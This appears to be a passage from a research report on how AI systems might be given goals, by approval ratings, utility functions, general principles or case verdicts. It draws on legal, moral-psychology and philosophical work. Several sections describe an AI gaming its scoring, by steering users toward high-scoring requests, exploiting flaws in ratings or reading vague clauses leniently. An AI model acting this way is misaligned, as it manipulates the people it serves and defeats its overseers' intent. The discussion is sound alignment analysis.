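The proportional ratings must be quite precise to work for other bridges too. If Hugh rated the detour 0.995, Arthur would avoid this bridge but cross one with a 0.3% chance of collapse, a gamble worth about −2. Only 0.999 gives the right answer for every level of risk. So if Arthur thinks Hugh knows more than it does, Hugh's ratings must match a utility function for these three results, apart from the choice of scale.

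Giving verdicts is still easier for Hugh than writing a complete utility function, because he only has to compare the possible results of one decision at a time. Arthur never compares a rating for crossing a bridge with a rating for fetching juice, so Hugh can use a different scale for each decision. To write a complete utility function, Hugh would have to put bridges, juice and medicine on the same scale.

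If Hugh rates actions by what Arthur knew, he doesn't need exact numbers, but he does need to know that Arthur thought the risk was 1%. Christiano recommends using both remedies, and says this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and why. The deliberation then has to include facts about the AI, but only about its evidence, much like the fact that the absent-minded driver can't tell the exits apart. The deliberation becomes circular if Hugh also has to predict how Arthur will drive once it is on the bridge.

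### Scoring actions after very long reflection

A later proposal, QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), combines ratings of actions with the two things Christiano wanted to avoid, extreme reflection and powerful optimization. Leake and Persson (2023) start with a real person who has a certain file on their computer. The AI predicts what answer the person would have saved if the file had instead contained a question, such as "return a good scoring of actions". The answer is a piece of mathematics that gives every available action a score. It can also use another run of the same process with a new message, so the person can continue reflecting for as long as they want.

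The AI then looks for an action with a high expected score. Leake describes this general approach as writing down a fully formal goal and then building an AI to maximize it. QACI's AI acts only once. Its action can be any of a large set of bit strings, so it might be the program for another AI. The person who scores such an action has to consider everything that could follow from it, and the AI's very strong search could find any flaw in the scores. Judging the action is therefore about as hard as defining a good future, and a mistake could be just as dangerous.

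Leake and Persson considered asking for a utility function over worlds, but wrote that this "doesn't look like it helps in any way." They didn't expect it to make the person's answer easier for the AI to guess. One possible benefit was that an AI with a utility function might disregard the possibility that it is in a simulation set up to mislead it, since it could affect very little of the future from inside one. They weren't sure this would work or help much.

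In a later exchange with Cleo Nardo, Leake described a version that does ask for a utility function, over policies in this case. Nardo wanted to know why the AI couldn't just ask the predicted person what to do. Leake answered that the AI doesn't know exactly what the person would say, and should take all the possibilities into account before it chooses.

Suppose the AI has three models of the person. The most likely, at 40%, would score a bold plan 10 and a cautious plan 8. The other two, at 30% each, would score the bold plan 0 and the cautious plan 7. Weighted by probability, the bold plan averages 4 and the cautious plan 7.4. An AI that averages over all three models therefore picks the cautious plan, while one that relies on the most likely model picks the bold plan.

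This example is a good reason to ask for numbers instead of a single recommendation, but scores for actions work just as well as a utility function, and the 2023 version of QACI already averages such scores. Like the bridge, the example shows that the deliberators have to say how much better one option is than another, but not that they have to evaluate whole worlds.

Averaging carries its own risk, because hypotheses that are probably false can still influence the final choice. Nardo imagines that the AI gives a 5% probability to hypotheses in which the process has gone wrong and returns malicious scores. In the bridge example, suppose those scores are 1 for crossing and 0 for the detour. With the proportional ratings making up the other 95%, crossing gets 0.991 and the detour gets 0.949, so the AI crosses. Leaving room on the scale for a disaster puts the proportional ratings so close together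 that a small malicious influence can reverse their order.

Nardo suggested that the AI should instead choose one hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and act on it. This gives a 95% chance of acting on a good hypothesis, though Nardo wasn't sure it would be safer overall. It also loses some of the benefit of averaging. In the example with the bold and cautious plans, choosing at random gives an average score of about 6.0 instead of 7.4. Leake and Persson mention that the different scorings could also bargain with each other under rules that make threats less effective. Utility functions would need the same kind of protection.

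Nardo also suggested that the AI could ask what the best action is in its present context, and take it. The person would then have only one situation to think about, and wouldn't need to understand policies or utility functions. The AI wouldn't search through a huge number of options for the one with the highest score, so it would be less likely to find one that exploits a flaw in the scoring. However, the AI can't do better than the person's recommendation, and the person can't coordinate this choice with the AI's other choices, as someone writing a policy could.

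Earlier in the exchange, Nardo had asked what would happen if there were no function that the AI ought to maximize. Leake answered that asking for a utility function loses nothing, because it can express any preference between actions. If the predicted people think that maximizing utility is a bad idea, they can return a function that favors building a different kind of AI, such as one that asks people what they want. Leake is right about what a utility function can express, but the predicted people still have to find the right one. Nardo's argument is about which question people can answer well, and a question about a single context seems easier.

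### Do human values fit a utility function?

There may be no right utility function to find. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people often have no settled preference between two very different options. For example, someone might choose between staying in a democracy where they are likely to be poor and moving to a country where they would be comfortable but have no political freedom. They may have no preference between the two and still not think they are equally good. If they did think the options were equally good, a slight improvement to one, such as a little more money, would decide the matter, and often it doesn't.

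A utility function can't represent people being undecided between two kinds of life. It has to give each one a number, so one will be higher or the two will be equal. An AI that maximizes the function might then push people toward one kind of life before they have decided what they want.

A rational agent doesn't need a complete utility function, and neither does an AI. The usual objection is that gaps in an agent's preferences let others exploit it. Suppose it has no preference between A and B, or between B and a slightly worse version of A. Someone could get it to swap A for B, and then B for the worse A. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the agent can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

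They also think that people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other in a particular case, even if they won't do so in general. A doctor with one bed and two patients has to choose, and can often give reasons for the choice without having a formula for the value of life. This is a strong argument for asking about particular cases, because it concerns what people are able to judge and doesn't depend on how long they reflect or how hard the AI searches. But it doesn't cover every case. The person choosing between two countries also faces a particular decision and still can't rank the options, and a rating from 0 to 1 would force a comparison anyway.

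Scoring each context separately can also give an AI a reason to influence what its user asks for. If it can earn a score of 9 for tidying a kitchen but only 4 for helping to write a will, and it wants a high total score, it has a reason to persuade its user to ask for more tidying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the AI should have preferences only between outcomes that involve the same sequence of contexts, so that it has no reason to prefer one request to another. They don't know how to build this at scale. Christiano's Arthur avoids the problem more simply. It considers only the rating of its current action, so it has no reason to steer people toward easy requests unless Hugh rewards it for doing so.

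The criticism of utility functions doesn't apply to every standing answer. People can write a principle that freedom and comfort both matter without fixing an exchange rate between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend something closer to principles than to verdicts. They would have an AI follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on.

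Their reason is that an AI can learn very little from a preference alone. If someone chooses one research paper over another, the AI can't tell from the choice whether they thought it was more original, more useful or just shorter. Without knowing the reason, it has little basis for predicting what they would want in a new situation. A long list of case verdicts has the same weakness if it records only what people decided.

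## Do people judge better from principles or case by case?

An AI can generalize more from principles than from a list of verdicts, but only if people can state principles they would stand by. The best evidence on whether they can comes from courts, ethics committees and psychology experiments.

### Cases judged one at a time

In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) asked whether verdicts that seem sensible separately still seem so side by side. They recruited 1,035 jury-eligible people in Travis County, Texas. Each person read about a large company that had either injured someone or caused a financial loss, and decided how severely to punish it. In one case a child needed hospital treatment after a childproof cap failed, and in another a company sold repainted cars as new. Each person then read a case of the other kind, said which company deserved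 more punishment, and chose a punishment for the second company.

When people judged an injury case alone, the median award averaged $1 million across three such cases. When they compared it with a financial case, the award rose to $2.25 million. Awards in the financial cases didn't change significantly. The same pattern appeared when people rated how severe the punishment should be instead of naming a sum, and when they said how much they would give to charitable causes. On average, they said they would give more to causes that protected human health, such as detecting skin cancer in farm workers, when they compared them with environmental causes, such as protecting the places where dolphins breed.

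The researchers' explanation is that people judge a case against others of the same kind. Most people would call an eagle large and a cabin small, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. Similarly, a shocking fraud stands out among frauds, while a serious injury may look fairly ordinary among injuries. People give full weight to their belief that injuries are worse than financial losses only when they see both. *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (Rachlinski, 2006) describes a reversal in which people gave larger awards for fraud when they judged the cases separately, but larger awards for injury when they judged them together.

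People also have trouble turning a moral judgment into a number. In earlier work, Sunstein and two of the same colleagues found that rich and poor, old and young, and different ethnic groups agreed on average about which injury cases deserved more punishment, but agreed much less about how much money to award. Even after discussing a case, different mock juries sometimes chose awards that differed by a factor of 100 or more. So one jury might award $1 million in case A and another $5 million in case B, although both would say that A was worse.

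This second problem does little harm to an approval-directed agent like Christiano's Arthur, whose overseer, Hugh, can use a different scale for each decision. The first problem is more serious if Hugh rates each action separately. Suppose Arthur can fund either a reef project or a cancer screening program. Hugh might rate the reef project 0.9 because it is excellent for a conservation project, and the screening program 0.8 because it is good for a health program. Arthur would fund the reef project, even if Hugh would choose the screening program after seeing both. Deliberators can avoid this by looking at all the options together.

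The deliberators would still need to decide what else to compare the AI's choices with. Sunstein and colleagues considered showing juries cases from other categories but rejected the idea because any small selection would be arbitrary, and someone who wanted a higher or lower award could easily pick cases to produce it. An AI that prepares the case file could influence the deliberators in the same way without telling them anything false.

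General rules can have the same flaw. The researchers also looked at the fines that US law sets for breaking various regulations. Within one area, such as workplace safety, worse violations usually carried higher fines. Across areas, the fines made little sense, because the people who set them had dealt with one kind of misconduct at a time. So writing general rules in advance is not enough to make them consistent. Whoever writes a rule also has to consider the other rules it should fit with.

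### Rules drawn from a vivid case

People often arrive at general rules from particular cases. In common-law countries, a court settles a dispute and gives a reason, which guides later courts. Lawyers have traditionally seen this as a strength, because a real dispute shows the judge how a rule will affect real people. Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that the dispute can also mislead the judge about what later cases will be like.

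He relies partly on research showing that people overestimate how common something is when an example comes easily to mind. After a hurricane, for instance, they expect more hurricanes. A judge who has spent weeks on one dispute may assume that most future disputes will resemble it. The judge also has to decide who wins, and may choose whichever rule most directly gives the right result in that dispute.

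Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a libel case the US Supreme Court decided in 1964. The Court had almost no experience with libel. The plaintiff was a powerful Alabama official, and large damage awards threatened the civil rights movement. The Court adopted a rule that made it very hard for public officials to win libel suits, and no other country adopted it in the next forty years. Schauer thinks the same judges would almost certainly have written a different rule if someone had simply asked them for one about libel and public figures, though he doesn't claim that the rule they adopted is wrong.

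An experiment by Holyoak and Simon, which Rachlinski describes, shows how a case can change someone's general views. Participants decided whether a person was liable for posting allegedly defamatory material on an internet bulletin board. Part of the question was whether such a board is like a newspaper, which would give it more protection. Participants who read good things about the defendant's character were more likely to find for the defendant. They also changed their opinion about whether the internet is like a newspaper to support the result they wanted.

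This is a problem for an AI that asks deliberators to explain their verdicts and then applies the explanations to other cases. If they reached a verdict out of sympathy, their explanation may be a general claim they would have rejected in another case. It is still useful to ask for the reason as well as the verdict, but the AI shouldn't assume the reason came before the verdict.

People who write rules without a case to decide can also fixate on one example. In the late 1970s, chemical waste leaked into homes at Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Congress responded with a law that made anyone who had left waste at a site, and any past or present owner of the land, liable for cleaning it up, however careful they had been. Rachlinski argues that this suited Love Canal, where a single company had dumped the waste and could afford to pay, but that at many other sites some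 of the companies were insolvent, so the others had to pay far too much. The law also set cleanup standards that made sense for a residential area but were wasteful for undeveloped land.

Schauer accepts that imagined or remembered examples can distort a rule. He suspects that they do so less than a real dispute the judge has to resolve, but offers this only as a hypothesis for others to test. He bases his argument against the courts on general findings about human judgment, not on a comparison of rules made with and without such a dispute. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, finds his warnings persuasive but thinks his overall conclusion may be too severe. According to Rachlinski, Sherwin's reason is that judges also have to compare each case with earlier ones, which gives them some protection against being overly influenced by the latest one.

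Schauer advises courts to decide early cases narrowly and wait until they have seen many before stating a broad rule. Deliberators could do the same by judging a wide range of cases before writing any principles. But he warns that people who wait may still see every later case in terms of the first.

### Agreeing about cases but not about reasons

The experience of a US commission on research ethics suggests that verdicts are safer than principles, although principles have so far seemed somewhat safer in this report, as long as the people who write them look widely enough. In the mid-1970s, Congress asked eleven people to recommend rules for experiments on human subjects, including children and prisoners. Five were scientists, and the others included lawyers and theologians. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked with them for several years, recalls in *Equity and Principles* (1982)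 that many observers expected endless argument, and one joked that the commission would settle "matters of eternal principle" by six votes to five.

The commissioners came close to agreement on almost every recommendation, even quite detailed ones, by taking one difficult class of cases at a time and comparing it with clearer ones. They began to disagree when they asked which principles justified their conclusions. Catholics gave Catholic principles and humanists gave humanist ones, and in Toulmin's words "they could not agree why they agreed about it." He thought they were plainly more certain of their shared judgments, such as what kind of consent researchers need for a study of five-year-olds, than of any principle behind them.

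Toulmin concluded that principles mainly connect a person's moral judgments to their other beliefs, rather than providing the foundation for those judgments. *The Abuse of Casuistry* (Jonsen and Toulmin, 1988) goes further and argues that moral understanding lies mainly in recognizing clear examples of things like cruelty or fairness, many of which a small child can recognize. On this view, people settle harder cases by asking which clear example each one most resembles.

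The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who also worked on the jury study, calls agreements of this kind "incompletely theorized". People with different moral theories can often agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, without settling which theory is right. This lets them live and work together while keeping their deepest beliefs. Sunstein points out that people can also agree on an abstraction, such as equality, but disagree about what it requires.

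The law also required the same commission to identify the basic principles of research ethics. Halfway through its life it held a four-day retreat, according to an account published by HHS, the US health department. It settled on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice, as Bioethics Today's *In Memoriam A Tribute to Tom L Beauchamp 1939 2025* recounts. Beauchamp, a philosopher who joined the staff to help write them up, recalls in an interview published by HHS that he asked the staff director what they meant. The director wasn't sure, and wasn't sure the commission was either, but said it was Beauchamp's job to find out.

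So the commissioners could agree on principles, as long as the principles left a lot open. If deliberators gave an AI those three phrases, it would have to work out what they meant, as Beauchamp did, and most of what it did would depend on its interpretation. The commissioners' agreements about cases gave people much more guidance on what to do.

But most of those agreements were recommendations for whole classes of research, meant to cover many studies nobody had yet proposed, rather than verdicts on single cases. In this report's terms, they were standing answers, though much narrower ones than "justice". Toulmin's story is therefore better evidence for preferring specific rules to grand principles than for deciding each case separately. It is also one participant's recollection, and he had a philosophical position to defend.

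Cases can divide committees too. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, describes a hospital committee that tried to write a policy on blood transfusions for Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse them on religious grounds. It couldn't agree on what to do when a pregnant patient refused a transfusion that would save her life. Some members thought she had the same right to refuse as anyone else, while some doctors saw the fetus as a second patient. After two years and several changes of mind, the committee gave up on a policy. It instead described the competing principles and left the decision to the patient and her doctor.

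A committee may also look more united than it is. Benjamin notes that a commission with no power except persuasion needs near-unanimity to have any influence, so its members have a reason to compromise. A British committee on embryo research recommended allowing it for the first 14 days after fertilization. Some members who supported this as a workable policy may still have thought that all such research was wrong, or that the limit was too strict. An AI that treated the 14-day rule as their considered opinion would have misunderstood them. To learn what they valued, it would need to ask them separately, before they started looking for a compromise.

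Toulmin himself describes conditions in which judging case by case stops working. For about the first three hundred years of Roman history, the priests who acted as judges didn't have to give reasons or cite rules, because Rome was small and its people shared a tradition and trusted the priests. As the city grew, it needed more judges, whom people trusted less, and officials began using rules to keep decisions consistent. Schools also needed rules to teach, and the empire needed them to reconcile the laws of its many peoples. An AI that makes millions of decisions for people with different traditions is much more like the empire than the early city.

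### The same question in the abstract and in a case

People sometimes give one answer to a general question and the opposite answer about a particular case. Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, described an imaginary universe where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. They asked one group whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Another group read about a man in the same universe who kills his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary, and 72% said he was fully morally responsible.

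The participants didn't necessarily contradict themselves, because each group answered only one question. But an AI that learned from the first group would excuse everyone in that universe, while one that learned from the second would blame the murderer.

One explanation is that the murder makes people angry. In a further experiment set in the same universe, Nichols and Knobe found that 64% of people said a rapist could be fully morally responsible, but only 23% said so of a man who cheated on his taxes. However, Feltz and Cova (2014) combined the results of many such studies and found that emotions had little effect on people's opinions about free will. So anger is probably not the whole explanation.

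Legal training doesn't seem to prevent the effect. In *Legal Decision-Making and the Abstract/Concrete Paradox*, Struchiner, de Almeida and Hannikainen (2020) found that both professional judges and laypeople sometimes came to opposite conclusions about a legal issue depending on whether they considered it in general terms or through a case.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and has to decide which organizations receive it. Participants chose between pairs of possible recipients, and a computer learned a model from these choices. They also built a second model by writing explicit rules that gave points for factors such as poverty and distance. When they saw the two models side by side, most preferred the one learned from their choices. This suggests that people can recognize their priorities more easily than they can write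 them down. But the group was small, and it made only one familiar kind of decision, for which learning from choices should work best.

### Which answer is the mistake?

Some of the experiments that Rachlinski describes have a correct answer, and they don't support the view that either one is always more reliable when someone's principle and verdict conflict.

In one puzzle, people see four cards showing E, F, 3 and 8, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards to turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on the back. The answer is E and 8, but fewer than 25% of people get it right. In another version, the cards are replaced by four people in a bar, who are a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, and the task is to say whom to check for underage drinking. About 75% of people correctly choose the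 beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. Here the familiar case helps people see what the rule implies.

Medical test results, by contrast, are easier to judge by thinking about the whole group than about one patient. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test is right 90% of the time. Of 1,000 people, about one is ill and probably tests positive, but so do about 100 healthy people. A patient who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of having the disease, though many people say 90%. Deliberators who judged each patient separately could easily approve far too many risky treatments.

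Some errors in moral judgment are fairly clear, even though there are no agreed answers to check them against. In another experiment that Rachlinski describes, participants set the compensation for a pilot who survived a plane crash in the Arctic and then died while walking to a town. They awarded more if he had almost reached it. It is easier to imagine him surviving in that case, but few people would accept a law that based compensation on the distance to the nearest town. The verdict seems to be the mistake here, because it depends on a factor that people would reject in a general principle.

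Toulmin gives an example where the rule seems to be the mistake. A disabled woman whose benefits didn't cover her rent and food started a telephone answering service from her bed. When the welfare office found out, it cut her benefits and told her to repay some of what she had received. She killed herself. Reducing benefits when someone's income rises may sound fair in general, but probably none of the people who wrote the rule wanted it to do this. A television reporter who covered the story said there should be a rule to prevent such things, but Toulmin would rather have let the local office bend the existing rule.

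In both examples, most people who see the principle and the verdict together know which one to give up. The case of the murderer in the determined universe is harder to resolve. Some philosophers think the abstract answer is correct and that the horror of the crime distracts people from it. Others think people only understand what responsibility means when they think about someone who has done something terrible, so the concrete answer is the better guide. Philosophers have considered both kinds of question for centuries and still disagree, so showing deliberators the conflict may not settle it.

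Sunstein and colleagues think people judge better when they compare cases, and that most people would have more confidence in those judgments. But they admit that judgments can be consistent and still wrong. They would prefer some inconsistency to judges who are reliably biased toward one side.

### What courts and legislatures do well

Neither general principles nor case-by-case judgment is always better, so Rachlinski asks which problems suit each. Legislatures make general rules and are used to trade-offs, because money spent on one project can't be spent on another. They can study statistics about everyone a rule will affect. Courts hear mainly from the people in one dispute and tend to blame individuals for things their circumstances partly caused.

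But courts see the same problem many times and from different sides. When credit card companies attract customers with low initial rates, a legislature considers whether to take a profitable practice away from them. A court may hear from a customer who wants money back, and later from a company that wants a customer to pay. Judges who see both cases can more easily notice that their answer depends on who is asking. Courts are also good at sorting cases into categories. Products can injure people in countless ways, but American courts have reduced these to three questions: whether someone made the product badly, designed it badly or failed to warn about it.

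Rachlinski concludes that lawmakers often get the division of labor between courts and legislatures backwards. Legislatures would do better with old problems such as tobacco, which require weighing a lot of evidence and many interests. Courts may be better at finding the common causes of sudden disasters, where a legislature is likely to write a law that fits only the latest disaster.

A predicted deliberation that gives verdicts would not automatically have the strengths of the courts, which come from many judges working separately, with higher courts to correct them and later courts free to ignore their worst decisions. Rachlinski thinks the US Supreme Court is much more prone to lasting mistakes because there is no court above or beside it. An AI that always consults the same predicted people is in a similar position. It could instead predict several separate groups, describe the case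 to each from a different side, and look at where their verdicts differ.

### If the deliberators had unlimited time

The people in these studies had minutes or hours, or at most a few years of meetings. Some of their mistakes would probably disappear with more time. Comparing every pair among 100 kinds of harm takes 4,950 comparisons, or 825 hours at ten minutes each. That is too much to ask of a jury, but the simulated people in Christiano's 2012 proposal could do it in a tiny fraction of the time they have. They could also learn statistics properly and read thousands of libel cases before writing a rule about libel.

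Other mistakes may survive deliberation. Schauer cites experiments in which a number influenced people's answers even after researchers had told them not to use it. If the first case deliberators discuss influences them in a similar way, they could spend a very long time building a careful theory around it. Talking to one another may not help either. In the jury research that Sunstein and colleagues describe, discussion tended to raise awards and left juries as far apart as before. Those juries had little time, but nothing in the result suggests they were slowly converging.

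Disagreement about principles may also last. Benjamin argues that people can hold conflicting moral outlooks that are equally reasonable, and that appeals to abstract principles can't remove the conflict. If he is right, Catholics and humanists might still disagree after a million years about why researchers need a child's consent, while agreeing that consent is needed. Coherent extrapolated volition acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. If it required agreement on principles, it might do very little, because people might agree on almost none of them even while agreeing on much of what to do.

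Sunstein and colleagues raise a deeper doubt about whether people have a consistent set of moral intuitions to discover. Much research suggests that people work out their preferences as they go, and that those preferences depend on how the options are presented. With enough time, deliberators could still make their opinions consistent, but the opinions they reach might depend on the order in which they consider the cases. An AI would then have to predict that order as well as how people would respond to the cases. If it could choose the order, it could influence their conclusions.

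## Who applies the principles, and does that reopen the loop?

Even if the deliberators settle on principles they would stand by whatever order they considered the cases in, the AI still has to work out what those principles require in each situation, such as whether very sugary lemonade is harmful. If it decides by asking what the deliberators would say about the lemonade, it is again predicting their judgment of a particular case.

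### Rules and the cases they miss

Aristotle describes the difficulty in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to be general, but it isn't possible to make a correct general statement about some things, so even a good law sometimes gives a bad result. His remedy is equity, which corrects a law where it fails because it is general. A judge who meets a case the legislator didn't foresee should decide it by "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present", and by what he would have put into the law if he had known.

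Equity is therefore an ancient form of predicted deliberation. It combines two predictions that can differ. One is the verdict the legislator would give on this case if he were present. The other is what he would have put into the law, an amendment that applies to every similar case and to any judge.

The standard example in modern legal philosophy is a rule against taking vehicles into a park, which comes from Hart's (1958) *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that a general word has a core of clear cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones, where there are reasons for and against using the word and no agreed usage to decide between them. He later called this the *open texture* of rules. He considered it more of an advantage than a defect, because it lets people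 interpret a rule sensibly in circumstances that nobody imagined when it was written.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with a case from what looks like the core. Local patriots want to put a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car, but it isn't clear that the rule forbids the memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller used this example to argue that a rule's language can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

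Hart seems right about most cases. Nobody needs to think about the rule's purpose to know that a family car has to stay outside the park. But Fuller's truck is a problem for an AI that consults the deliberators only when a word is unclear, because "vehicle" is clear in this case and the AI would never ask.

The deliberators could add a second rule, such as that bicycles count as vehicles and memorials don't. Someone would then have to decide whether the rule covers a child's tricycle, or a memorial truck that veterans drive in a parade once a year. Kant pointed out in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that a rule for applying a rule has to be applied too, which would require yet another rule. He concluded that applying rules depends in the end on judgment, which people can practice but can't get from a further rule.

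Wittgenstein gives an example with a very simple rule, "add 2". A pupil who has learned to continue a series this way does it correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and thinks he is going on in the same way. What he wrote up to 1,000 fits "add 2", but it also fits "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that", and he could misunderstand any further explanation in the same manner. On Wittgenstein's account, the explanations stop because people have had similar training and respond to it similarly, not because someone finds a rule that nobody could misread.

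For an AI, the explanations stop at whatever its training has taught it to do. However many instructions the deliberators write, the last step from the words to an action depends on those trained habits, so the deliberators' principles alone never determine what the AI does. This needn't be a serious problem, since nearly everyone who learns to add 2 does it correctly.

### Would better principles leave less to judge?

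Some philosophers think that no amount of careful drafting would be enough, because morality doesn't consist of principles. The best known of these *particularists* is Jonathan Dancy, who summarizes the view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. His central claim is that a feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another. Illegality is usually a reason not to do something, but it can be a reason to do it, as a protest against a law that interferes in private life. Being considerate usually makes an action better, but it doesn't improve the act of wiping a torturer's brow.

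Dancy argues that reasons for belief plainly work like this. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who knows they have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. He sees no grounds for expecting moral reasons to work differently.

If Dancy is right, principles could mislead an AI without any sign that something was wrong. Each one would be right about the cases the deliberators had in mind but might be wrong about others. Dancy thinks a judge can learn from earlier cases how a feature might matter in a new case, but never how it must. This looks like a strong argument for asking for verdicts rather than principles.

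*Generalists* answer that particularists have only refuted badly written principles. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, accepts that a sadist's pleasure may not count in favor of an action, but says the principle should be about non-sadistic pleasure. Similarly, the principle about keeping promises should cover only morally permissible promises that nobody obtained by coercion or deception. He also thinks some of Dancy's examples mention only part of the reason. For example, a place being deserted may be a reason to go there on a sunny day and to stay away at night. But each underlying reason, that the visit would be pleasant or that it would be traumatic, always counts in the same direction.

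Dancy replies that adding conditions in this way has no obvious stopping point. He also says that the conditions aren't part of the reason. My promise is a reason to act, while the absence of coercion only allows it to be one. This second objection matters to philosophers who want to know what makes an action right, but much less to someone writing instructions for an AI, because the AI will behave the same whether a clause states a reason or a condition.

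The stopping point matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge's view that reasons depend on context, but in a regular way. On their view, a limited number of features can be reasons, and a limited number of circumstances can cancel or reverse them. They argue that people couldn't judge new cases reliably unless morality had such a pattern. Critics answer that people know a lot in other areas without relying on principles, and that even wise people may fail in completely new situations.

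Suppose there are 20 such features and 30 circumstances that might affect each one. The deliberators would have to settle 600 combinations, and another 8,700 if pairs of circumstances can also matter. With enough time, they might get most of what the generalists promise, as long as the list is finite.

Hooker and Dancy disagree about how much principles can settle, but even Hooker thinks that applying them takes judgment. On the kind of generalism he defends, a principle determines whether a feature counts for or against an act but not how much, so someone has to weigh the features when they conflict. Someone also has to decide what counts as coercion. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of a principle that teachers should set work suited to their students' abilities. A teacher could know every fact about the students and still have to decide how difficult is too difficult.

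Generalists and Dancy also disagree about *special pleading*, in which people sincerely but wrongly conclude that their own case is an exception. Generalists think it helps to adopt a principle before one's interests are involved. Dancy advises looking at the case again, as hard as one can. That could work for an honest person, but it is poor advice for an AI that benefits from a lenient reading, because looking harder gives it more chances to find one.

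### The interpretation dilemma

General principles leave room for judgment, and the deliberators face a dilemma over who supplies it. If the AI interprets the principles itself, its own reading decides the cases they leave open. If it predicts how the deliberators would interpret them in the case at hand, it is asking for a verdict on that case, and the loop returns.

In the medicine shipment example, suppose the deliberators have never heard of the town or the AI, and write the principle "Send medicine where it will do the most good." The clinics will prepare only if they predict a delivery, and so far they haven't. "Will do" could refer to the clinics as they are, so the AI should wait, for a result of 6. It could also refer to the clinics as they would be if they could rely on the AI to deliver, so the AI should divert, for a result of 10.

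An AI that interprets the principle itself will get 6 or 10, depending on how it reasons about being predicted. If it instead predicts how the deliberators would interpret the principle in this case, they will want to know whether the clinics are ready. That depends on what the clinics expect the AI to do, so "wait" and "divert" are both self-consistent again. Asking for general principles was meant to avoid this loop, but it returns even though people wrote the principle without thinking about any AI.

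The danger of giving the AI discretion depends on how the AI uses it. As with mistaken ratings, gaps in the principles become more dangerous when the AI searches through many plans. If it looks for the highest score and reads unclear clauses in whichever way raises that score, it will choose plans that depend on those clauses far more often than chance would suggest. An AI that tries to read the clauses as they were intended has no reason to prefer such plans.

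The loop also returns more strongly for some questions than for others. People can say whether "vehicle" should include bicycles without knowing who will be cycling, but to say whether this AI should ride through the park this afternoon, they have to think about how it rides. So the AI could use the second half of Aristotle's formula and predict the amendment the deliberators would have made if they had thought of such cases. An amendment is another standing answer, which people can often write without picturing the AI.

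This works least well in the hardest cases. When the meaning of a word doesn't settle a case, people ask what the rule is for and what would follow from each reading. If AIs will ride most of the bicycles in the park, the consequences of allowing bicycles depend on how AIs behave. The AI would also have some influence over the amendment, because it decides when it needs one and which cases count as similar. A nighttime truck delivery could count as "emergency aid" or as "heavy traffic after dark", and the deliberators might well treat these differently.

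Another possibility is to give each word the meaning it had when the deliberators wrote it. Nothing the AI does now can change how people used "vehicle" in the past, so this doesn't reopen the loop. But past usage can't settle a case where people already used the word in different ways, and it gives the wrong answer about Fuller's truck if the people who wrote the rule would have welcomed the memorial.

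### Does a utility function need interpreting?

A utility function is a calculation rather than a text, so it could avoid the dilemma by leaving nothing to interpret. This works only if the things it refers to are things in the AI's own model of the world.

The deliberators will probably think of worlds in terms of people, homes and pain. The AI's model may instead consist of particles, or of millions of learned quantities that have no names. Let *s* be a state of the AI's model and *m*(*s*) the description that the deliberators would recognize. The AI has to calculate

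U( m(s) ).

Even if U is perfectly exact, *m* is an interpretation, and someone has to choose it.

Suppose that in 1900 some deliberators wrote a function that gives one point for every living person. They would hardly have noticed a gap in the definition, because when someone's heart or brain stopped, the other soon stopped too. Ventilators later allowed a body to have a beating heart and no brain activity. One translation of "living person" counts such a body and another doesn't, although they agree on almost everyone in 1900. If an AI could easily make a million of these bodies, it would get a million points under the first translation and none under the second. A question that affects few hospital patients could then determine what a powerful AI does with most of its resources.

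The deliberators could write the translation themselves, as a program that takes a complete physical description of the world and returns the number of people alive. This closes the gap as long as the AI's physics matches theirs. But an exact definition can still be wrong. If the program counts heartbeats, the AI will make the million bodies, and the definition leaves no room for anyone to correct it as Aristotle recommends. Vague words at least let a well-meaning reader do what the deliberators wanted.

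The simulated people in Christiano's 2012 construction could study the AI's world and translate their values into its terms. But the AI is part of that world, so studying it would give them another reason to model the AI. They could avoid this by writing a translation for every kind of world model they can think of, something like a conditional policy for interpretation, without asking which model this AI uses. That would take a very long time, and it would fail if the AI used a kind of model nobody had thought of.

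### How differently do AI models read the same principles?

Companies already train language models to follow written principles, so researchers can measure how much room for interpretation such principles leave. In a method called *constitutional AI*, people write a list of principles, but models do nearly all of the interpreting. A model uses the principles to criticize and rewrite its own answers. A model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and the developers train on those judgments.

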